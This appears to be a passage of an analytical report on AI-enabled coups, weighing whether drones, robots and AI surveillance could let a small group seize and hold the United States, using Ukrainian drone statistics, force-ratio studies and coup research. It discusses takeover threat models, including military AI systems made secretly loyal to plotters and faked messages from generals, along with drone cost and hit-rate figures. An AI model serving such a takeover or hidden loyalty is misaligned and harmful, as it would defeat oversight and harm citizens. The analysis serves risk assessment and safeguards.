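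Forethought recommends that once AI becomes good enough at designing weapons, neither companies nor small groups of officials should be allowed to develop weapons with it without substantial oversight from other parts of government. This would give a legislature or court the right to inspect a build-up before it was finished. The oversight would have to be in place early, because a president who already had the force could ignore inspectors, and the head of a company that owned the best AI might be supplying the software inspectors used to check on him.

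## What can cheap attack drones do, and what can they not do?

A few thousand small drones are much easier to build and hide than a robot industry. If they were enough to take control of a country, most of the skeptics' argument would fail. The reason to think they might be enough is that a drone assembled in a workshop can now destroy a tank or a bomber.

The FPV drones that Ukraine used against Russian bombers in June 2025 cost $600 to $1,000 each, according to *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. An A-50 radar plane, which the drones also attacked, costs about $350 million. A group could buy 10,000 such drones for $10 million, which isn't always enough for one new Western tank. One-way attack drones cost more (most outside estimates for a Shahed fall between $20,000 and $50,000), but they can fly more than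 1,000 km with a much larger warhead. One could conclude from these prices that force no longer needs heavy industry and that a rich plotter could easily pay for an arsenal.

### How much of the damage in Ukraine comes from drones?

Ukraine's defence ministry says drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). By Ukraine's count, drones caused 32,739 of 46,230 Russian losses in September, or 71 percent. These figures come from a party to the war. An intelligence service in Latvia, which isn't fighting but strongly supports Ukraine, puts the share at 70 to 80 percent for both sides (AzVision, *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties*, 2026).

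The true share may be somewhat lower, because drones film their own hits and artillery shells don't. Ukrainian units also have a reason to record every hit, because confirmed hits earn them points they can exchange for more drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That is a share of attacks, not casualties, so it is compatible with the 71 percent.

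Some of the best evidence on equipment comes from Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, who regularly visits units at the front. In February 2025, he and Nick Reynolds reported that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Drones also keep vehicles away from the front. Watling's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Ukrainian surveillance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front in the first 24 days of August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. The Ukrainians hide their tanks too. A platoon commander in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) keeps his under netting because FPV drones would hit it repeatedly in an open field.

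A hit doesn't always destroy the target. Ukrainian analysts believe their drones have destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as Ukraine publicly claims, because Russian crews recover and repair many of the guns.

### From drones bought to targets hit

Most attack drones miss or never arrive. Watling and Reynolds found in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, depending on the pilot and the part of the front. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report which found that only 10 to 20 percent of drones reached their target without AI-assisted navigation, but 70 to 80 percent did with it.

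Air defence is the main obstacle for long-range drones. Ukraine's air force, which is a party to the war, says about 15 percent of Russian drones got through between April and June 2025, up from 5 percent in the first quarter. *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn* (Petriv, 2025) takes these figures from the Financial Times. Some of Russia's drones are decoys that it does not expect to hit anything.

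The table converts these rates into numbers of hits, assuming prices of $1,000 for an FPV drone, $300 more for AI guidance (the price Steckler gives for one Ukrainian module) and $35,000 for a one-way attack drone.

| Drone and conditions | Share that reach a target | Hits per 1,000 drones | Drone cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV with AI guidance | 70–80% | 700–800 | $1,600–1,900 |
| FPV, Ukrainian front, early 2025 | 20–40% | 200–400 | $2,500–5,000 |
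| FPV without AI guidance, CSIS estimate | 10–20% | 100–200 | $5,000–10,000 |
| Russian one-way attack drone, spring 2025 | 15% | 150 | $233,000 |
| Russian one-way attack drone, early 2025 | 5% | 50 | $700,000 |

FPV drones are cost-effective despite their high failure rates. Watling reports that a suitably modified armoured vehicle can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that crews can repair. If 30 percent of drones arrive, landing 15 hits takes about 50 drones, or $50,000, a small fraction of the price of a tank.

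More recent figures suggest better results. Ukraine's commander-in-chief claimed more than 11,000 drone sorties a day and over 150,000 verified targets in March 2026, according to The Public's *Ukrainian drones have changed the course of the war* (2026). That is about 44 targets for every 100 sorties, although some sorties may only have carried supplies or watched the enemy. Ukraine also claimed that drones killed or seriously wounded almost 34,000 Russians that month, or about one for every ten sorties. Inflicting casualties on that scale takes thousands of sorties a day, even when each drone is cheap.

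Small changes in air defence greatly affect the number of hits. When the share of drones that Ukraine stopped fell from 95 to 85 percent, the number getting through tripled. Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026). If 5 percent had got through all year, there would have been fewer than 3,000 hits; at 15 percent, there would have been more than 8,000.

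Russia's defences have improved. A RUSI study summarized by Euromaidan Press (2025) found that Russia can shoot down most of Ukraine's long-range drones around the targets it chooses to protect, but can't protect everything. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that Ukraine often has to send more than 100 drones in one direction to exhaust the defences there. Even expensive weapons become less effective as the enemy adapts. American GMLRS guided rockets hit their targets nearly 70 percent of the time in 2022, but often only about 8 percent of the time in 2025.

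Jamming can stop a radio-controlled FPV drone by cutting the link to its pilot. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which physically connects them to the pilot's location. Jamming also interferes with the defender's own drones and radios, so armies can't jam everywhere all the time. Watling adds that FPV drones don't work in bad weather, and that troops can shoot them down fairly easily and protect fixed positions against them.

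The average success rate can be a poor guide to a small group's chances. If 30 percent of drones reach their targets over a year, that could mean about 30 percent on any given day, or nearly all on clear days and none in a storm or near a strong jammer. A small group may get only one attempt, whereas an army can wait for better weather and try again. But few capitals at peace have defenses like Ukraine's network of jammers, radars and interceptor crews, so a first attack on one could have a much higher success rate than the wartime average. Drones of unknown origin closed large European airports several times in 2025, including those in Copenhagen and Munich.

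### Operation Spider Web

The best example of what a small number of drones can do is the attack on 1 June 2025, when the Security Service of Ukraine, the country's domestic intelligence agency, struck four air bases deep inside Russia. One was in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The drones took off from trucks parked near the bases, so they flew only a short distance and were inside the defences before anybody could react.

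President Zelensky said that preparing Operation Spider Web took "a year, six months, and nine days", according to the defence publisher Janes. The Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* describes much of the preparation. Agents set up a front company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, with an office near the local branch of Russia's security service, and hired Russian drivers. The agency smuggled 150 drones into Russia and got its people out before the attack. Its best special-operations pilots then flew the drones from a command post, and Zelensky was in constant contact with the agency's head.

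Of the 150 drones, 117 took off. A truck on its way to a fifth base, in the Far East, caught fire and exploded. The drones burned only grass at one of the four bases.

The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia’s rear* claims that drones hit 41 aircraft worth over $7 billion. A NATO official counted about 40 damaged aircraft but said that only 10 to 13 were destroyed, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reports an American estimate of up to 20 aircraft hit and around 10 destroyed. Three months later, *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025), by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, estimated that 12 to 14 bombers were out of service, at least temporarily, or about a fifth of Russia's combat-ready Tu-95MS and Tu-22M3 bombers.

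Even on the lower estimates, Ukraine used about nine drones for each bomber it put out of action. All 117 drones together cost perhaps $117,000. Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year, so Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that it will need at least seven years to replace its losses. (The price of the drones leaves out eighteen months of work by an intelligence agency, which must have cost far more.)

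Russia moved many of its surviving bombers to the Far East, where a typical mission against Ukraine takes about 23 hours instead of four or five. Even so, The Insider found that the average number of drones and missiles Russia fired rose from about 90 a day in January to 140 a day in August.

Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) treats the operation as a blueprint for future warfare. CSIS attributes its success more to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics than to new technology. A year later, CEPA concluded that others could not easily match the resources behind the operation, but that smaller attacks are possible and easy to scale up.

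Plotters in their own country would have some advantages over the Ukrainian agents. They wouldn't have to cross a hostile border, and senior officers among them would already know which units and buildings matter. They would also have less need than a country at war to repeat the attack. But the Security Service had a state and most of the public behind it, so it could have carried on even if it had lost its agents in Chelyabinsk. A private group's plot would probably have ended if the police had caught its helpers during those eighteen months.

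### How many people stand behind each drone?

A human pilot still flies nearly every attack drone in Ukraine. Steckler found that every uncrewed system there needs at least one pilot and that many need a crew. Onboard AI can recognise some kinds of target, navigate without satellites, and, if the link to the pilot breaks, keep going towards a target the pilot has already chosen. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, are still immature. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells AI guidance for drones, called the state of swarming "overstated". The Spider Web operation may have used AI to help with aiming, but Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot.

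One experienced commander told Watling that his pilots would never use automatic lock-on if they could keep the video feed, because lock-on makes them much less effective against most targets. This can be true even if the impressive figures for AI guidance are right. Guidance helps when jamming has cut a drone's link, but a skilled pilot with a good picture does better than the software. A drone that reaches its target may also miss the part it needs to hit, and Steckler notes that AI-assisted strikes are still imprecise.

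Ukrainian intelligence says Russia had 80,000 soldiers in drone units at the start of 2026 and planned to have 165,000 by the end of the year (Forces News, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War estimates that Russia made around two million FPV drones in 2025. That is only 25 for each drone soldier, or about one every two weeks, although these soldiers also fly other types of drone and have many duties besides flying. In a study of how Ukraine trains its pilots, Matlack and Gill (2026) cite an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 percent of a mission's success.

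The number of pilots limits how many drones a small group can use at once. If each flight takes 20 minutes, including preparation, 20 pilots could make 60 flights an hour and would need about a week of nonstop flying to use up 10,000 drones. Any of the pilots could also report the plan or refuse to attack his own government.

Advanced AI could remove this limit, and would probably replace the pilot first. An AI in a data center could fly drones remotely, but it would need the same fast, unbroken connection as a human pilot, which jamming could cut. An AI on board wouldn't need the connection, but small drones can't carry much computing power. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions. Reasoning models are still far too slow for combat on such hardware. Better chips and software will reduce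 this gap, and Forethought's scenarios assume AI that has closed it. The need for many pilots therefore makes it doubtful that a small group could do this with 2026 technology, but it is weak evidence that one never could.

### What drones did for the Houthis

The Houthis, an armed movement that most governments do not recognize, control Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and most of the country's population. From November 2023 they attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea with drones, missiles and explosive boats. They sank four, and most large container lines rerouted their ships around Africa. In July 2024 one of their long-range drones killed a man in Tel Aviv, well over 1,500 km from Yemen.

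The Houthis, a movement in one of the world's poorest countries, could therefore disrupt a major trade route that they could never have patrolled with a navy. But they depended on another state's industry, because Iran supplied them with weapons, parts and training.

The Houthis took Sanaa with ground forces in September 2014, years before they had long-range drones. Thousands of their fighters entered the city with help from army units loyal to a former president, Ali Abdullah Saleh. The Houthis have ruled ever since with gunmen, police, courts and prisons. In August 2025 an Israeli air strike killed their prime minister and several other ministers. They named a replacement and went on governing, since Israel had nobody on the ground to take over.

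Even one drone can cause great disruption. According to CEPA, a single Iranian Shahed, probably launched from Lebanon, hit a hangar at a British air base in Cyprus in 2026. Hotels and airlines then reported mass cancellations. The strike hurt tourism, but it did not give the attackers control over anyone in Cyprus.

### Have drones changed war, or added to it?

Scholars disagree about how much of this is new. In 2022 Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued in *International Security* that drones had not revolutionised war. They studied the wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones continued an old contest between hiding and finding, and that well-run air defences and jamming could stop them. But the larger drones in those wars cost millions of dollars each, and the paper came out before either side in Ukraine was using cheap ones by the million.

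Later work reports larger effects. *Precise Mass in Action*, a RUSI Journal article on Ukraine's one-way attack drones, concludes that current drones can have a strategic impact on the country they attack. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, written by Molloy for the Australian Army's research centre, finds effects at every level from the individual soldier to strategic command.

Skeptics reply that Ukraine relies on drones partly out of necessity. Justin Bronk of RUSI warns Western armies not to copy that reliance, according to Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*. Senior officers in Ukrainian drone regiments told Watling that they use FPV drones very inefficiently because they lack alternatives. Artillery shells arrive faster, hit harder, and work in bad weather and under jamming. Watling still calls constant observation, mostly by drone, the most transformative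 part of the war.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as a revolution. Both sides can accept that drones cause most casualties and that armies still need guns, armour and infantry. For a takeover, it matters more that drones have so far been much better at stopping others from taking ground than at taking it. In Ukraine they have made movement extremely dangerous for everyone, and the front has moved slowly for years. The Latvian intelligence report concludes that drones make a strategic breakthrough by either side less likely.

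### What remains after the strike

Blocking movement can be very useful in a coup, and drones could do it by making the roads into the capital deadly for loyal units. Russian forces have done this to Ukrainian supply routes along the whole front since early 2025, according to another Institute for the Study of War report. Ukraine's drones cover a belt about 30 km deep. Both armies rely on steady supplies and many thousands of people to do this, but plotters would need to block only a few roads, for much less time. Cheap drones therefore help officers who already have some troops more than they help a company head who has none.

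Drones can also kill leaders, though the record is mixed. In August 2018 two drones carrying explosives blew up near President Nicolás Maduro during a parade in Caracas. He was unhurt, and his government arrested dozens of people. Drones also failed to kill Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, at his home in 2021. Better drones would succeed more often, but somebody would still have to replace the dead leader. The United States used troops to seize Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president took over the same government.

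Attackers still need soldiers on the ground to capture a position. Watling describes how the most successful Ukrainian units do this over five to ten days. Drones watch the position, mine the roads behind it, hit its bunkers and pin down its defenders. Then infantry arrive in armoured vehicles and clear the trenches with grenades, and fresh infantry dig new positions to hold the ground. Commanders who use this method estimate that they lose 5 to 10 percent of their force in a successful attack, compared with up to 50 percent when an assault that doesn't use the method fails. These estimates come from only two commanders, but they suggest that drones can greatly reduce an attacker's losses without removing the need for soldiers.

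Ground robots with guns have begun to do some of this work. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. The Russians surrendered, and drones led them to the Ukrainian lines. This is an exception to the rule that a drone can't arrest anybody. But the soldiers could see that the alternative was death, and Ukrainians were waiting at the other end to search them and lock them up. A police officer, by contrast, usually has to find one particular person in a building full of other people, get through the door and bring that person out alive.

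Drones can kill a city's residents without giving the attacker control of the city, as Kherson shows. Russia occupied Kherson in 2022 and governed it until Russian soldiers retreated across the Dnipro river that November. Since then, Russian drone pilots have hunted civilians in and around the city so often that people call it a "human safari". The Institute for the Study of War reports that a United Nations inquiry found these tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Many residents have fled, and those who remain risk their lives to buy food. But Ukrainian officials still run the city, and Ukrainian police still patrol it.

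## How large a force does it take to seize and hold a country?

To govern Kherson again, Russia would need soldiers and police on the city's streets. Military planners often estimate how many from the force ratio, which is the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. Their usual rule of thumb is 20, which would mean 6.8 million for the United States, with its population of about 340 million.

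Coup plotters, by contrast, have overthrown governments with a few hundred soldiers, and Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks 10,000 drones might be enough. His number is 680 times smaller than the planners' number, mainly because he is estimating the force needed to seize the top of a government, while they are estimating the force needed to hold a country where many people resist.

### Where the figure of 20 comes from

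The figure comes from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, a 1995 article by James Quinlivan of RAND, an American think tank. He argued that the force needed to keep order depends on the size of the population and has little to do with the number of guerrillas. Most of the force guards towns, controls movement and cuts insurgents off from people who might help them, and that work grows with the number of inhabitants.

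Quinlivan illustrated this with cases that ranged from ordinary policing to long insurgencies.

| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 |
| Police in the United States, 1993 | 2.3 |
| Indian campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
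| Northern Ireland | about 20 |

Only Malaya and Northern Ireland come close to 20 per 1,000. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and never said 20 was the right number. But the US Army and Marine Corps' 2006 counterinsurgency manual, as quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), gives 20 per 1,000 as a common minimum and 20 to 25 as the usual range. The manual also warns that no fixed ratio guarantees success.

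The Americans could police their zone of Germany with 2.2 constables per 1,000 people because the country had surrendered and hardly anybody was fighting them. A new ruler whom people accept could manage with about as many police as the country already has.

### Does the rule hold up?

Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (Security Studies, 2011) tested the rule that defeating an insurgency takes 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, using statistical models and data on 171 campaigns since the First World War. Governments did somewhat better when their forces were large relative to the population of the area they were fighting in, but Friedman found no threshold at 20 per 1,000 or at any other number. Many governments won with far fewer troops.

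A year earlier, *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), a study for the Pentagon, had found more support for the rule. It analysed 41 campaigns and estimated that a government has a 50 percent chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and a 75 percent chance with 40. Those estimates imply roughly a 55 percent chance at the rule's minimum of 20 per 1,000, which is only slightly better than even. The study counted a stalemate as a success because the insurgents hadn't won.

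The exact percentages from Kneece and colleagues deserve little weight, because they count four losses among the campaigns with more than 20 troops per 1,000, while figures a few lines later imply seven. But their result is closer to Friedman's than it looks, since a probability that rises smoothly from 50 to 75 percent has no threshold either. In both studies, governments may have sent the most troops to wars they were already losing, which would make troops look less useful than they are, and this problem is hard to fix.

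The required force can also be estimated from the number of insurgents. The Dupuy Institute studied 83 conflicts and found that governments with more than ten troops for each insurgent nearly always won. If one American in 1,000 took up arms against a new regime, a ten-to-one ratio would require 3.4 million troops. The United States has more privately owned guns than people, so a resistance would not be short of small arms.

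The number of troops needed also depends on the plotters' methods. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that governments need more troops to protect or coerce a population than to hunt insurgents. In campaigns abroad, coercion took more troops than winning people over. A small group that has just seized power illegally would probably have to rely on coercion.

### What the ratios mean for the United States

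The table applies several ratios to the whole country, to the Washington metropolitan area (about 6.4 million people) and to the District of Columbia alone (about 700,000).

| Soldiers and police per 1,000 | Whole country | Washington area | District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (ordinary policing) | 780,000 | 15,000 | 1,600 |
| 5.7 (Punjab) | 1.9 million | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| 20 (the rule of thumb) | 6.8 million | 128,000 | 14,000 |
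| 40 (75 percent chance of success) | 13.6 million | 256,000 | 28,000 |

The United States has about 1.3 million troops on active duty, somewhat under 800,000 in the reserves and National Guard, and more than 700,000 police officers. Together they come to about 8 per 1,000 inhabitants. So even if every soldier and police officer obeyed the president, they would make up less than half the force recommended by the rule of thumb for a nationwide insurgency.

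The capital is much easier to hold. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, the National Guard brought about 26,000 troops to Washington in two weeks, or roughly 37 for every 1,000 residents of the District. A head of state who could count on that many troops would have enough to hold the city. A company head with 10,000 drones could face the same troops coming to remove him.

Quinlivan warned against assuming that a capital will be easy to control. Many capitals now have millions of inhabitants, and they are often the centre of the disorder. An intervening force loses credibility if it doesn't control the capital quickly. He calculated that keeping 10 troops per 1,000 people in a city of one million could tie up about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. Such deployments wear an army down partly because soldiers need time at home. If a third of the force is always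 away on six-month tours, each soldier gets only 12 months between tours.

Robots don't need rest or time off, so the ratios overstate how many of them a regime would need. Staffing a post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week. A police officer on a 40-hour week covers about a fifth of that after holidays and training, and a soldier who works 12 hours every day covers half. If robots could do the whole job without breaks, 1.4 to 3.4 million of them could replace 6.8 million people. Charging and repairs would raise that number, and today's robots probably can't do the job at all. Even 1.4 million is about 14 times the number of humanoids and quadrupeds produced worldwide in 2025.

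### Why coups need so few soldiers

Plotters who want to seize the government have to persuade a few hundred commanders not to stop them, but they don't have to control the country's 340 million people.

The main account of how coups succeed is *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh analysed 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with people involved in coups. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each soldier wants to do what the others do, more than it is a battle or an election in which soldiers back the side they like. Soldiers don't want to kill their comrades, and picking the losing side can get them shot, so they try to guess who will win.

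Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an officer prefers the government. Backing it is worth 2 to him if it survives, backing the plotters is worth 0 if they win, and backing whoever loses costs him 10. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, he does better with the plotters when

10*p* − 10 > 2 − 12*p*

which is true once *p* is above about 55 percent. So an officer who dislikes the coup will still join it if he thinks it is somewhat more likely to succeed than to fail. Each officer who joins also makes success more likely, which persuades others. (Many officers have the further option of staying in their barracks until the outcome is clear, which usually helps whoever seems to be ahead.)

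This is why plotters used to rush to the radio station. In his AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes another method from Singh's book. The plotters call a meeting of senior officers, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others did agree.

Senior officers are best placed to carry out a coup because they can call meetings and give orders. In Singh's data, roughly two-thirds of coup attempts led from the top of the armed forces succeeded, compared with about four in ten led by middle-ranking officers and fewer than a third led from the bottom. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 245 successes in 491 attempts overall, or about half.

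A new group of plotters would not necessarily have an even chance. According to Capozza's *When Coups Win*, plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept. In this model, influence over the outcome comes from arms, command and being close to the centre of power, and extra people add nothing. The record of actual coups broadly fits the model.

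| Attempt | Approximate force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 (Kapp Putsch) | 5,000 | Took Berlin in a morning, gave up after four days |
| Ghana, February 1966 | 600 | Succeeded |
| Ghana, April 1967 | 120 | Took the radio station but failed |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | 4,000, with hundreds of tanks | Failed in three days |
| Turkey, 2016 | 8,651, by the army's own count | Failed overnight |

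The Soviet plotters included the heads of the army, the interior ministry and the KGB, but they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, and their soldiers were unwilling to storm the building where he was rallying opposition. In Turkey the plotters seized the state broadcaster, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets. Most of the army didn't join the coup. *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* (Aslan, 2020) compares that attempt with earlier ones by junior and mid-ranking officers, which succeeded in 1960 and failed in 1962 and 1963. It finds that coordination explains the results well.

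### Could 10,000 drones do it?

Davidson was asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast about the minimum set of robots for a coup. He pointed to coups in which a few battalions succeeded by seizing symbolic targets and arresting politicians, without defeating the whole military. He thought it might take "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones" to seize the key places and intimidate the key people, if AI were also very good at building alliances and making the group seem stronger than it is.

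He offered no calculation, so the number is best read as an informed guess. A battalion usually has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so 10,000 drones would outnumber the soldiers in a few battalions. But a small flying drone can't do some of a soldier's work, such as holding a minister prisoner for a week.

History supports part of the estimate. Fewer than 10,000 soldiers have often been enough to take over a government when the rest of the army stood aside. But those cases are weak evidence of how soldiers would react to a private drone army, because the soldiers who stood aside were usually watching men from their own army, under officers they knew. They could expect to keep their jobs and had reason to think their colleagues might support the coup.

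Officers who saw a company's drones would learn that the company was dangerous, but not whether any other unit supported it. They could safely assume that their colleagues hated the idea of a chief executive taking over the country, which would make it easier for them to resist together. In the example above, an officer who values the government's survival at 10 instead of 2 switches sides only once he thinks the coup has a 67 percent chance of success. He would also start from a lower estimate of that chance.

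The plotters might get around this by killing or threatening commanders before they could talk to one another. They could also fake messages from generals announcing their support. The fakes might work for a few hours, but once officers know that anybody can fake a general's voice, they may also stop believing the real announcements that the plotters depend on.

The estimate is much more plausible for plotters who already belong to the state. A president could present the drones as part of the armed forces, and generals could give other units lawful-sounding orders to stay where they are. Davidson told AXRP that having 10 percent of the military's AI systems secretly loyal to the plotters could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Those other systems would be reliably passive, whereas human officers have to guess what everyone else will do. But someone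 would have to design them that way, and a well-designed military AI might be told to defend the constitution instead.

### What happens the next day

The Kapp Putsch shows that a force can seize a capital and still fail to control the country. In March 1920 a brigade of about 5,000 men marched into Berlin to overthrow the elected government. The army's leaders refused to fire on fellow soldiers, so the brigade met almost no resistance. But the government escaped and its supporters called a general strike, which as many as 12 million workers joined. Trains stopped, Berlin lost power and water, and officials at the central bank refused to give the plotters money. The plotters gave up after four days, even though the army's passivity on the first morning had given them what Singh's theory says they needed.

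Strikes and protests have also beaten governments that lasted much longer. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, and the violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns do better mainly because they attract more people, including friends and relatives of police and soldiers, and soldiers are more likely to disobey orders when people they know are in the crowd.

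Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in the data succeeded if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. That would be 12 million people in the United States. But in 2020 Chenoweth published two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and warned against treating the figure as a law. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. By Chenoweth's count, fewer than 34 percent of those in the 2010s achieved their goals, partly because governments learned to counter them. Other researchers, such as Alexei Anisin, argue that the original data left out relevant campaigns and that many supposedly nonviolent movements included riots.

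Bahrain is the more worrying exception because its police were less likely than most to change sides. Most of the protesters were Shia, while the monarchy is Sunni and had recruited many of its police from Sunni families and from abroad, including Pakistan and Yemen. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates then sent forces to support the monarchy. The uprising failed even though a very large share of the population had joined it.

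Robots would have even fewer ties to a crowd. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if only the military were automated, a coup in the United States would still cause national uproar and bring everything to a halt. He and Forethought's report describe the same two ways to overcome this resistance. Machines could shoot when soldiers would refuse, and robots could replace strikers.

Obedient machines would remove an important protection, the ability of soldiers to refuse orders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and crowds blocked the first units that tried to enter the city. China's leaders then brought in roughly 200,000 soldiers, about 20 for every 1,000 residents. With obedient machines, they would not have risked another general's refusal, but they would still have needed enough machines to clear the streets of a huge city.

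Strikes are a harder problem for the plotters, because using armed machines to shoot striking train drivers doesn't get the trains running. In an interview republished by The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says there is a "phase shift" when AI can fully replace people, because until then a leader still depends on the humans who work with the AI. But a regime could threaten those workers, and many strikers go back to work once they think they have lost.

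In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson imagined a million drones following individuals around to make reluctant people work. That is a hundred times his estimate for the coup, but still only about three drones for every 1,000 Americans.

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 with almost no fighting, but it has not had enough troops to hold the country. Doctors, teachers and railway workers went on strike, and many protesters took up arms after the army began shooting them. By 2023 outside analysts put the army at around 150,000 personnel, or fewer than 3 for every 1,000 of the country's 54 million people. In late 2024 a study commissioned by the BBC found that the army fully controlled only 21 percent of the territory, although it still held the biggest cities. It has since regained some ground.

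### Can surveillance replace manpower?

Surveillance might reduce the force needed to hold a country. A ruler who knew who was organising a strike could arrest fifty organisers instead of confronting fifty thousand strikers.

East Germany took this idea further than almost any other state before computers. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and at least 170,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million people. That is 5.5 staff and more than 10 informants for every 1,000 inhabitants. A force of the same size relative to population in the United States would have 1.9 million staff and at least 3.5 million informants.

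Even with all this surveillance, East Germany still relied on other forces, including roughly 80,000 police and 170,000 soldiers. Together with the Stasi's staff, that was about 21 per 1,000 residents, although most of the soldiers were there to face NATO. The country also hosted more than 300,000 Soviet troops. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting. Nobody gave the order to stop the march, the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The regime had the manpower and knew who its opponents were, but its leaders and commanders weren't willing to start a massacre.

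AI could do much of the Stasi's work with very few people. Stasi officers steamed open letters, listened to telephone calls and typed up what informants told them. Software can now transcribe and search far more conversations than the Stasi ever could, and people carry phones that record where they go. Plotters would still need access to the data, which they might get by taking over the state's own systems.

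Evidence from China suggests that digital surveillance helps rulers. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. In a 2021 article in the American Journal of Political Science, Xu Xu compared Chinese counties that got digital surveillance systems at different times. The systems led to more arrests of political activists, but local governments also spent more on public security, when one would expect that spending to fall if surveillance mainly replaced police officers.

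China also needed many security staff in Xinjiang, the region where it has used such technology most heavily against its Uyghur population. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the authorities advertised about 100,000 security jobs there in a year, from 2016 to 2017, or around 4 for every 1,000 inhabitants. According to a leaked official bulletin, a data system there flagged 24,412 people as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally detained another 706. People still had to fetch the suspects the system found, guard them and run the camps.

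Surveillance greatly reduces the work of finding opponents, and it probably deters some people from protesting. It has not yet reduced the number of people needed to make arrests, at least where a government wants to arrest many opponents. The Chinese evidence also comes from a state with decades of experience and a loyal police force. A group that had just taken power would have the cameras but couldn't be sure that the police would act on the footage.

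### Which figure applies to which goal

For the United States, the evidence suggests very different forces for different goals.

| Goal | Approximate force | What else the plotters need |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the top of the government | Hundreds to 10,000 | Nearly all other armed units stay passive |
| Hold the Washington area against serious resistance | 130,000 to 260,000 | Loyal forces elsewhere can't retake it |
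| Govern a country that mostly accepts them | About 800,000 | Police, officials and workers stay in their jobs |
| Occupy a country that fights back | 7 to 14 million people, or perhaps 1.4 to 7 million tireless machines | Energy, repairs and replacements for years |

The upper figures for the capital and the occupation assume 40 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. All the evidence behind these numbers comes from human forces, so the estimate for machines is especially rough.

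Davidson's 10,000 drones belong in the first row. A president could plausibly go from there to the third row, because the police and civil service already work for him and many would carry on out of habit, fear or party loyalty. A company head who seized the White House with the same drones would need hundreds of thousands of police officers to start obeying him within days, before the strikes spread or the army recovered from its surprise. If they refused, he would need a force hundreds of times larger.

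## Can today's robots do the work of police, guards and occupying soldiers?

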